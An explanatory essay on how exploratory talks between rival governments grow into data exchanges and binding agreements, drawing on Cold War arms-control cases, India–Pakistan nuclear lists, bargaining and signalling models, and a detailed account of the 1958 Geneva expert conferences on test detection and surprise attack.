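# How low-stakes first contacts between adversaries develop into binding agreements

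## What counts as a contact, an exchange and a commitment

Rival governments sometimes start dealing with each other through talks that commit neither side to anything. Some of these talks go no further, but others have led, after months or decades, to regular exchanges of data and to agreements that bind both governments under international law. Most of the well-documented examples come from the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, on matters as different as nuclear tests, weather satellites and collisions between warships. Later examples come from relations between the United States and China, including talks on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. Whether the older cases can inform talks on AI depends on what the two sides settled first, what they put off, and whether the early contact helped cause the later agreement or merely came before it.

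### Three stages

A first contact is a round of exploratory talks that commits neither side and that either can leave with little harm to itself. An information exchange is an arrangement in which each side regularly gives the other data, notices or warnings. A binding agreement is a commitment that both governments accept as an obligation under international law, whether or not they call it a treaty. A political commitment is a government's public promise that creates no legal obligation.

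India and Pakistan's dealings over their nuclear sites include a contact, an exchange and a commitment. On 31 December 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The talks that produced the text were a first contact, since either government could have dropped them without breaking a signed promise. The agreement became binding on both states when it entered into force on 27 January 1991. It also obliges each country to tell the other every 1 January where its installations are. The two governments have exchanged lists on that date since 1992, most recently in 2026, as Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026). In this case the commitment created the exchange, so rivals need not move from contact to exchange to commitment in that order.

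A contact is low-stakes when both sides reveal little, give nothing up and can easily walk away. Two delegations may discuss even nuclear war at low stakes if they only compare general views, but a modest-looking proposal may carry high stakes if it opens a laboratory to foreigners. The Soviet Union made a high-stakes opening move in August 1985, when it stopped testing nuclear weapons with no assurance of a return and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Washington declined, and Moscow resumed testing after about a year and a half, as van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification*. Leaving can also become harder over time, because once two presidents have announced a dialogue at a summit, ending it is a public event.

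### From joint statement to ratified treaty

The joint statement is the least formal document governments use to record what they have agreed. The US Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer* groups it with statements of intent and declarations of principles. These documents typically contain political commitments, and governments may use them to announce plans to negotiate a binding agreement later.

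The memorandum of understanding is harder to classify. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes it as a less formal instrument, often used for technical or operational detail, that typically needs no ratification. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns negotiators against the common assumption that the title makes a document non-binding, because the United States has signed memoranda that it regards as binding. A memorandum's status depends on what the two sides intended, which drafters signal through their choice of words. Using "shall", "undertake", "Parties" and "entry into force" suggests a legal obligation, while using "should", "intend to" and "participants" suggests there is none.

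In *Maritime Delimitation in the Indian Ocean (Somalia v. Kenya)* (2017), the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found that a memorandum Kenya and Somalia signed in 2009 about their claims to the seabed was a treaty. It was a written agreement on matters governed by international law, it provided for its own entry into force on signature, and Somalia had authorised its minister to sign. Kenya had also registered it with the United Nations, and Somalia had waited almost five years to protest. The United States has treated some memorandums as binding and others as non-binding. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which set up the Washington–Moscow hotline, entered into force as a binding agreement on the day it was signed. The State Department has reported the Islamabad memorandum, which the United States and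 Iran signed on 17 June 2026, as non-binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, a briefing for the US Congress.

An executive agreement is a binding international agreement that the US president concludes without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. The president's authority to conclude it may come from an earlier treaty, a statute or the powers of the office. The category is one of American law. To the other government the text is simply an agreement, and it binds the United States internationally as much as a treaty would. A binding memorandum can therefore also be an executive agreement.

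A treaty in the American sense needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate before the president can ratify it, which means formally declaring that the country accepts the obligation. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974, but the Senate did not consent until 25 September 1990. The treaty limits underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and both governments said between those dates that they were keeping to the limit. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, even before ratifying it.

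Negotiators can also agree a text *ad referendum*, meaning it takes effect only once their governments have approved it. This lets scientists or lower-ranking officials settle the details while each government can still withdraw.

An agreement's formality is a poor guide to how much either side gives up. The threshold treaty was about as formal as an agreement can be, but its 150-kiloton limit did not apply until the spring of 1976. The United States used the delay to test new warheads at yields well above the limit, and American officials assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. Van der Vink and Paine judge that the United States probably chose this limit because it interfered so little with the American weapons programme.

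A binding agreement need not be enforced. *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, records that the agreement contains no compliance measures and that each country has questioned whether the other's list is complete. Yet *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets* (Husain, 2026) reports that the exchange in January 2026 was the 35th in a row. It took place less than a year after the two countries fought each other in May 2025. In 2024 the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, called the agreement the only instrument between the two that they have unfailingly implemented. One likely reason is that each country has to disclose only locations, not what happens at them.

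Some provisions bind the United States internationally but create no rights that anyone can enforce in an American court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies rules of international law, is working on a definition under which a non-binding agreement "as such" creates no rights or obligations. The chair of its drafting committee explained in Fife (2026), *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, that the definition includes "as such" because a non-binding text may still have legal consequences, for instance when lawyers interpret a treaty between the same states.

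### Confidence-building, verification and linkage

Many early agreements between rivals are confidence-building measures, which make military or technical activity more predictable without limiting weapons or capabilities. Examples include advance notice of a missile test and an incident channel, which is an agreed line for warning the other side about an accident or dangerous event. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) uses the term more broadly in *Military CBMs*, which also lists restrictions on the number of weapons in use. The narrower meaning is more useful for tracing how agreements develop, because it leaves open whether predictability ever led to limits. UNODA holds that successful measures can make more comprehensive agreements possible, but also that the number of measures a country adopts does not correlate with its security.

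Verification is the means by which one side checks that the other keeps its word. For the threshold treaty this meant estimating the yield of an explosion thousands of kilometres away from the seismic waves it sent through the Earth. American analysts used a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + correction,

where *M* is the measured seismic magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants derived from past tests. In 1974 they put the uncertainty at a factor of two. If a test had a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 percent of the measurements would fall between 75 and 300.

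The correction term caused more trouble than the random scatter. Hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves much more than the rock beneath the Soviet sites does, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. The effect was known. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons. Even so, the US government adopted a correction for Soviet tests only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, and from 1981 to 1990 it repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the accusations to that correction.

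As a remedy, the treaty's protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, but only upon ratification. The Senate twice failed to complete ratification, with some senators doubting that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The two governments did not share the data that would have improved the measurements until June 1988. Van der Vink and Paine believe that the dispute over verification was mostly a cover for a wish to continue testing. Their reading is not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group with its own test-ban project. Whether or not they are right, the two governments had made an exchange of information conditional on a commitment that required that information.

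Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on progress on another. During talks on a complete test ban in 1979, the American delegation proposed placing a US seismic station in Obninsk, Russia, and the Soviet side accepted a few months later. By then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, and the United States had restricted technology exports in response. It decided that it could no longer supply the equipment. The station had no connection with Afghanistan, and the United States lost a source of data it had requested.

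### Who does the talking

Diplomats sort contacts by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials. The Institute for Regional Security's *Track 1.5 Diplomacy* describes Track 1.5 as talks between officials and private experts, often on neutral ground provided by a non-governmental body. Track 2 talks are between private experts only. The less official the participants are, the less their words commit anyone, so the talks are easier to start but the results can be ignored more easily.

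Real contacts do not always fit these labels. On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, a state institution, to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country (NRDC, *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report*, 1986). No Soviet scientist could have admitted foreigners to the area around a weapons site without the government's permission.

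### US–Soviet relations, 1955–1992

The Cold War cases fall within the following sequence of events.

- 1955: American and Soviet leaders met in Geneva for the first time since 1945. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph it from the air.
- 1957–58: The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A year later experts from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss nuclear test detection and surprise attack.
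- 1960: Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris broke up.
- 1962: The discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries to the brink of nuclear war in October.
- 1963: They signed the hotline memorandum in June. In August, together with Britain, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground testing continued.
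- 1967 and 1973: Wars in the Middle East raised the risk of a clash between the superpowers. American leaders used the hotline in both, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.
- 1972: Nixon and Brezhnev met in Moscow in May, at the height of détente, a period of relaxed tension. The two navies' representatives signed an agreement on incidents at sea during the summit. The United States had first proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union had accepted in November 1970, as FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements* records (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists).
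- 1974–75: The two leaders signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and a year later an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.
- 1979: Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December, and détente ended.
- 1985–88: Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, which have exchanged arms control notifications since 1988.
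- 1991–92: The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Three months later members of NATO and of the former Eastern bloc signed an Open Skies treaty.

### The choice of cases

The closest comparisons are six historical cases: the expert conferences of 1958, the hotline, space cooperation, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, Open Skies, and US–China military talks since 1998. In each, the two sides were preparing for a possible war with each other, the early contact can be dated, and enough of the record is public to follow what came next. Some produced lasting agreements, others stalled, and Open Skies took 37 years to become a treaty, from which the United States and Russia later withdrew. The United States took part in all six, so they are weak evidence about rivalries that don't involve it.

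Successful talks are easier to find than abandoned ones. The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties and international agreements, and the United Nations publishes them. Talks that end without a text leave nothing to register and may survive only as a few memoranda in a closed archive. Political commitments are also hard to trace. US law did not require the State Department to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress until it was amended in 2022, and it exempts those made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that some legal scholars suspect this exemption leaves out a considerable number of instruments.

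## Why rivals might start small, and when that fails

Two rival governments can both want an agreement and still fail to make one, because neither knows whether the other would keep it. Scholars have proposed several ways to begin, but they disagree about how large the first step should be, since a small step is safe but may reveal little about the government that takes it.

### Safe gestures and costly ones

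In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood described the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats drew new threats from the other. He argued that either side could begin to reverse it with small conciliatory steps, without waiting for negotiations. A government would announce a step in advance, carry it out and see whether its rival reciprocated. If the rival did, the next step would be larger, as Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* explains. Osgood called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. Each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*.

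GRIT orders steps by risk, not subject, and Osgood recommended varying the subjects. A government takes bigger risks only as its rival gives more in return, so the rival largely sets the pace. The Belfer Center notes that President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's work when he made his overtures to Moscow in 1963. Kennedy may have acted on it, but after the Cuban missile crisis he had other reasons to seek an agreement.

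A hostile government could also make a small, reversible gesture, if only to put its rival off guard. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that a trustworthy government can instead send a costly signal that a hostile one would not copy, such as a concession that would hurt if the other side took advantage of it. Kydd defines a trustworthy government as one that prefers cooperating to exploiting a partner who cooperates. These signals can reassure when trustworthy governments will run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Kydd's first step is therefore bigger than Osgood's, and fuller cooperation can follow directly.

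In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) used laboratory experiments to test Kydd's model, in which well-meaning states can find signals costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. They found strong support for the direction of the effects Kydd predicted, but the experiments do not show that real governments often find such signals.

The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985 was a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because the United States kept testing while it lasted. Washington still declined to join. If van der Vink and Paine are right that it mainly wanted to continue testing, then mistrust was not the main obstacle, and a costlier signal would have made no difference.

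### Raising the stakes gradually

The economist Joel Watson gives a reason for starting small that doesn't depend on goodwill or sacrifice. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who jointly choose how much is at stake, then each decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. Neither knows whether the other is reliable. If the stakes begin low and rise gradually, an unreliable partner has reason to cheat early, when cheating does the least damage.

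The numbers in this example are invented. For every unit at stake, each side gains 1 from a round in which both cooperate. If one side cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater gains 2 and the victim loses 4. Cheating ends the dealings. One side is an opportunist who values the next round only 0.4 times as much as the present one.

If the stakes will jump from 1 to 10, the opportunist gains 2 by cheating now, or 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9 by cooperating now and cheating next time. The opportunist therefore waits, and the other side then loses 40. If the stakes will grow by only a fifth, waiting yields 1 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 1.96, slightly less than the 2 from cheating now, so the opportunist cheats at once and the other side loses 4.

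More generally, let each round's stake be *g* times the one before. Cheating at once beats waiting a round when

2 > 1 + 0.4 × 2*g*, that is, when *g* < 1/(2 × 0.4) = 1.25.

Waiting longer does not help the opportunist either. When the stakes grow by a fifth each round, even cooperating forever is worth only 1/(1 − 0.48), or about 1.92.

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the first stake. Two very suspicious governments could start with a hundredth of a unit and still expose an opportunist, provided that they raised the stakes slowly enough. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson similarly finds that cooperation between good partners is viable however pessimistic they are at the outset. But if two reliable partners raise the stakes by a fifth each round, they need thirteen increases to get from 1 to 10, and they forgo most of the benefits of cooperation in the meantime.

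They will also be tempted to skip straight to 10 after one round without cheating, since both then have reason to be more confident. If the opportunist expects this, waiting to cheat is again the better choice, and the good first round is no evidence of trustworthiness. A timetable therefore works only if both sides believe it will be followed. In Watson's work, this difference affects the pace. The most efficient arrangements separate good partners from bad ones quickly, unlike the outcome he obtains under a strong renegotiation condition.

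Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, studied the idea in the laboratory. Their subjects played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The researchers assumed that some people cooperate on principle as long as their opponent is likely enough to do the same. They reasoned that the second round's stakes should therefore be larger than the first's, "but not too much larger".

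### What the illustration assumes

The result depends on how impatient the opportunist is. One who values the next round at 0.45 times the current one has a threshold of about 1.11, and so behaves well while the stakes grow by a fifth each round. Once they stop growing, cheating yields 2 per unit and waiting yields 1.9, so this opportunist cheats when the stakes are highest and the damage is greatest. A government seldom knows how patient its rival is, so it can't calculate a safe rate of growth in advance.

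The victim must also notice the cheating. If it has only an even chance of doing so in each round, the opportunist cheats every time until caught, and with stakes growing by a fifth each round, the victim's expected loss rises from 4 to 10. Even those odds of detection may be optimistic for secret weapons programmes, where a violation may stay hidden for years.

A victim of cheating then has to walk away. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group critical of arms control, argues that the United States usually doesn't. It says American officials are reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the negotiating process, and that they keep to agreements long after their opponents have stopped. An opportunist who expected this would cheat in every round, and the victim would lose about 30 over the first five rounds of the illustration.

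But leaving at the first suspicion of a violation is also risky. In the 1980s, a seismological error led the United States to suspect that the Soviet Union was violating the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. If the United States had responded by abandoning the limit, it would have ended the arrangement over a mistake.

In the illustration, gains and losses are also proportional to the stake. A government can often arrange this with money or trade by offering a tenth as much at first. This is harder with secrets, because even a single visit to a weapons factory may give away something the host can't take back.

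### Contacts too cheap to teach anything

The opportunist's choice also depends on how much cheating yields. If it yields *T* per unit instead of 2, the opportunist cheats at once only when *g* is below (*T* − 1)/(0.4*T*). For *T* = 1.1 the threshold is about 0.23, so the opportunist would cheat at once only if the stakes fell by more than three quarters from one round to the next. At constant stakes the opportunist cooperates indefinitely, because cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, and cheating yields only 1.1.

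In that situation an opportunist and a reliable partner behave in the same way. A government that thought its rival had an even chance of being reliable should still think so afterwards, however many rounds have gone well, because the stakes were too low to show what the rival would do if it had more to gain by cheating. The government may have learned which officials can speak for the other side, or what the other side means by a technical term. This helps in drafting an agreement, but it isn't evidence that the other side will honour it.

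### Technical work as a beginning

Functionalists expect cooperation to spread for a different reason. The political theorist David Mitrany proposed in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that states hand practical tasks, such as running railways or shipping, to international bodies. Success in one task would create a need for cooperation in the next, and governments would come to rely on shared arrangements without first settling their political quarrels. Ernst Haas, who studied European integration in the 1950s, called a related process spillover. On the functionalist view, states would cooperate on technical matters first and on security much later. Functionalism is less specific about pace, which depends on how soon one task turns out to require another.

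Cooperation on a minor issue may not create a need for cooperation on a more serious one. Meteorologists who exchange observations may find that they need faster communication lines, and their governments may agree to build them, but weather forecasting doesn't require a limit on missiles. For cooperation to spread that far, it has to change something else, for example by giving officials experience working with each other or by creating a group at home that wants the dealings to continue.

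Experts can also reach agreement by leaving out whatever would make it matter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution agreement that many scholars regarded as a success for international networks of experts. The negotiators won consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. The case shows that experts can agree without changing what their governments do, but it is only indirect evidence about security talks between rivals because the plan dealt with pollution, not weapons.

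### Agreements that ask for little

Downs and colleagues have the same doubt about treaties in general. They were responding to scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that states usually comply with their agreements even though hardly anyone punishes violations. These scholars argue that most violations come from unclear texts or a lack of administrative capacity, and that consultation and technical help fix them better than threats do.

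Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning with that of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done any harm. The district's orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less. She counts mistakes at concerts, finds as few as in a rival district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect someone to break. A good record of compliance may therefore show only that they chose easy commitments.

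Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, the arms agreements of the 1970s were shallow. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests was also shallow.

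Their model of a trade agreement shows why states' success in keeping a shallow agreement is a poor guide to whether they will keep a deeper one. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of complying, so deterring cheating requires a longer suspension of the deal. Two periods of suspension are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. With the figures they chose, even permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Two governments that had kept a series of small promises could still find the next one unenforceable.

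Downs and colleagues themselves write that changes in technology, prices, governments and ideas have led to more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. If so, a shallow agreement may be worth having because it keeps officials in touch until such a change comes. They also accept that the treaties on missiles and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War were deeper and had no provisions for enforcement. But they doubt that these treaties are strong counterexamples, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have built the weapons was disappearing.

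Negotiators can also change what they regulate. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so ships no longer had to carry ballast water in their oil tanks. Port officials could check a ship's certificate and detain the ship, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. The new commitment was more demanding than the old one, but violations were easier to see and punish.

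### Hard bargaining over lasting agreements

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, offers another reply to Downs and colleagues. He points out that they had not shown that American and Soviet leaders saw themselves as giving up valuable deep agreements because they couldn't enforce them. Two states have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and they usually want different deals. Fearon therefore models cooperation in two phases, first a contest over terms and then a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each side may cheat.

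In the first phase there are two possible deals, and each side holds out for the one it prefers. Holding out is costly because both go without an agreement in the meantime. If they don't settle at once, the average delay in Fearon's model is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]),

where *x* − *y* is the difference in value between the two deals, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two sides' costs of going without one, and *r* is the rate at which leaders discount the future. Fearon gives an example in which the difference is 1, each side's cost is 5 and leaders discount by 10 percent a year. The average delay is then one year, and the two sides agree within that year about 63 percent of the time. With a discount rate of 2 percent, the same formula gives five years.

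Leaders who care about the future are less likely to cheat, but they also have more reason to fight over terms they will have to live with for decades. Fearon's model implies that rivals will reach agreement faster when the deal is due to expire soon or when little depends on which version they choose. Starting small may not help if both sides believe that a modest first agreement will set the pattern for all later ones, because they could then bargain over it as hard as over a major treaty.

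Fearon finds this kind of waiting in the early Cold War. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He thought the United States could outlast its rival and get better terms later, so he saw no reason to give up American bargaining power for little in return.

When governments think no deal would be enforceable, Fearon expects them to discuss how to make monitoring possible, to sign vague texts for political effect, or not to bargain at all. The model therefore implies that a framework for further talks may be a first step toward a binding agreement or a substitute for one, and observers can't always tell which from the wording.

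Fearon predicts long standoffs in some cases but not all, and bargaining theory gives no clear answer once the two sides can choose among many possible deals instead of two. He also suggests that established forums can make bargaining easier, because repeated negotiations create precedents that both sides come to see as natural places to settle, and because public failure becomes more embarrassing. An early contact could help in these ways even if neither side learned anything about the other's honesty.

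### Inspections that expose too much

When the American envoy Averell Harriman assured Nikita Khrushchev that the United States would not use inspections for spying, Khrushchev compared inspectors to a mouse in a room with cheese. "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese," he said. Coe and Vaynman (2019) centre their explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* on this worry. An arms agreement has to make cheating visible enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep to the deal.

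Suppose an agreement is worth signing only if inspectors have at least a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, but any arrangement that gives them more than a 50 percent chance would expose the host to attack. No level of inspection would satisfy both governments, even if each would honour the agreement. Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the two sides could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

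Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

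Revealing weakness can be as dangerous as revealing strength. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low some of its stocks of war material had fallen. The naval powers instead limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count from outside the shipyard. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch to making warplanes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such dual uses affect arms control in general.

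Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three settings, Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure counts arming in periods when the problem arose, whether or not the problem caused it. Governments also have reasons to exaggerate the problem. Fearon notes that American military objections to monitoring under SALT I were often an acceptable cover for disliking the terms, and van der Vink and Paine say much the same of the test-ban debate.

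The conflict between inspection and secrecy can also ease. In talks on intermediate-range missiles from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see too much. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at a single production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military used secrecy mostly to hide its incompetence, and the two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

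A neutral inspector could in principle report only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust the inspector to keep everything else secret, and the CIA's use of the UN inspection teams in Iraq gives a suspicious government reason to doubt that. Satellites avoid this problem because the observed state doesn't have to admit anyone. In the early 1970s they made it possible to verify limits on missiles in fixed silos, but they could not reliably track the intermediate-range missiles, which moved on mobile launchers at night.

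## The two expert conferences of 1958: test detection and surprise attack

The Western and Soviet blocs faced the conflict between inspection and secrecy at two conferences in Geneva in 1958. At the first, scientists took seven weeks to agree on a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests. At the second, on guarding against surprise attack, the delegations met for more than five weeks and never agreed on an agenda. The first conference led within months to negotiations and a halt in testing, but the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, which the scientists had found hardest to detect.

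### An offer Washington did not expect Moscow to accept

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was suspending nuclear tests. It had just finished a test series, and the United States was about to begin one. President Eisenhower needed a reply that did not look warlike, and in two letters that April he suggested that technical experts from both sides study how to monitor a ban. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) recount that Secretary of State Dulles thought Soviet acceptance extremely unlikely. The State Department sent the second letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons. When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted on 9 May, the administration had no agreed view of what it would do if the experts succeeded.

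The two governments also disagreed about whether an agreed report would oblige both sides to stop testing, as Moscow held. The delegations argued over this for the first two days in Geneva, until the Soviet side asked for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions, and then gave way.

James Fisk, a physicist and vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western panel. The other two American members were also physicists. The administration had tried to balance opinions on a test ban by leaving out the strongest advocates and opponents. Britain, France and Canada also sent scientists. Yevgeni Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin, as a full member. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he was helping to set the Soviet position. The State Department sent three junior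 officers as advisers.

Dulles told the American experts to treat their task as purely scientific. No system could catch every explosion, so somebody had to decide how small a test could safely go undetected. This was a military and political question, because it depended on what a rival could learn from small tests, but the administration left it to the delegation. One of the administration's few political instructions was that the system must cover mainland China. Because the United States did not recognise the Chinese government, the experts were not allowed to mention China and had to ask for a "worldwide" system.

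### From one underground explosion to 170 control posts

The experts could detect explosions in the air by sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris, but only seismic waves were sure to escape from a test deep underground. The United States had carried out just one such test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion called Rainier in September 1957, and the experts had to extrapolate from it. A station in Alaska, about 2,350 miles away, had recorded the signal, but its staff had known when to expect it.

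The Western scientists relied on the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction. An earthquake usually pushes it outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others, so a clear inward movement at any station means that the event was an earthquake. If every station records an outward movement, the event could still be either, and an inspector would have to find radioactive material at the site to prove that it was a test.

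The experts considered three systems, which differed mainly in how small an underground test they were meant to catch.

| Proposal | Control posts | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | By a Western estimate, identifies 5% of 1-kiloton, 50% of 5-kiloton and 90% of 20-kiloton explosions |
| First Western | About 650 | Identifies 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
| Second Western, adopted | 160–170 on land, about 10 ships | Recognises about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few of those equivalent to 1 kiloton |

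The adopted system would also have had a good chance of detecting tests in the air down to one kiloton. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville, an adviser to the Western delegation, wrote that it would have put 15 to 20 posts in the Soviet Union, each with about 30 specialists. He counted these posts as one of three major Soviet concessions. The second was to allow occasional sampling flights over Soviet territory, in Soviet planes on routes fixed in advance, with foreign observers on board. Aircraft collected debris sooner than ground stations but could also be used for spying. The third was to let inspectors visit the site of a suspicious event.

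Fisk wanted the report to describe all three systems and their limits, but Fedorov would accept only a report that recommended one. Fisk then asked Washington whether the second Western system was an acceptable risk, received no assurance, and agreed to it anyway on 11 August. The American government had in effect left its scientists to make the political decision to reach agreement. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that American officials later concluded that the Soviet government must have made a political decision to reach agreement.

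The experts' report of 21 August specified the equipment for each post and how many posts each continent needed. It estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year, at a strength of about five kilotons, would look like possible tests. It said little about inspections beyond stating that the control body "can send an inspection group" to an unidentified event. The experts did not settle who would order an inspection or how many there could be. Fedorov had proposed that each post have only one or two staff from the other side, but the Western scientists refused to discuss the proposal because it was political.

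### Surprise attack

Khrushchev proposed the second conference on 2 July, the day after the first one opened, and the United States accepted on 31 July. The two governments disagreed about its scope. In a broadcast that the CIA monitored on the opening day, Moscow said the task was to prevent surprise attack in combination with steps toward disarmament, and that it was useless to consider one without the other. The American military wanted to discuss only inspection.

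The president's science adviser, James Killian, had warned in July that this would not work. The problem, he wrote in *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles*, was "wholly different in kind and in magnitude" from test detection. An intercontinental missile would arrive about 30 minutes after launch, so watching for launches could never give more warning than that. To gain time, observers would have to look for preparations, such as fuelling missiles or moving bombers forward, but a government might make the same preparations because it feared an attack. Killian thought that observation might give reliable warning only if the two sides had also agreed to limit the number or location of their weapons, since a breach of those limits would itself be a warning. A working group of officials and scientists, which included the Air Force general Curtis LeMay, came to a similar conclusion in August.

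The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, still insisted that the delegation discuss inspection alone. One reason was the success of the first conference. *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (1958) reported that officers were privately saying they had heard before that talks would be merely technical. Then the experts had agreed, and public opinion had pushed the United States into stopping its tests with no inspection system in place. The officers feared that talks about limiting bombers and missiles would go the same way. At a meeting of senior officials, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles was willing to let the delegation study such limits beforehand, but not discuss them in Geneva without asking Washington first.

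Five NATO countries and five members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, met on 10 November. William Foster, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the American delegation, which included military staff and the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter as an adviser. Vasily Kuznetsov, a first deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation. The Soviets proposed inspections in a zone reaching 800 kilometres either side of the line dividing Europe. These inspections would have revealed troops massing in Germany but not missiles deep inside the Soviet Union, and Foster considered the proposal obviously inadequate.

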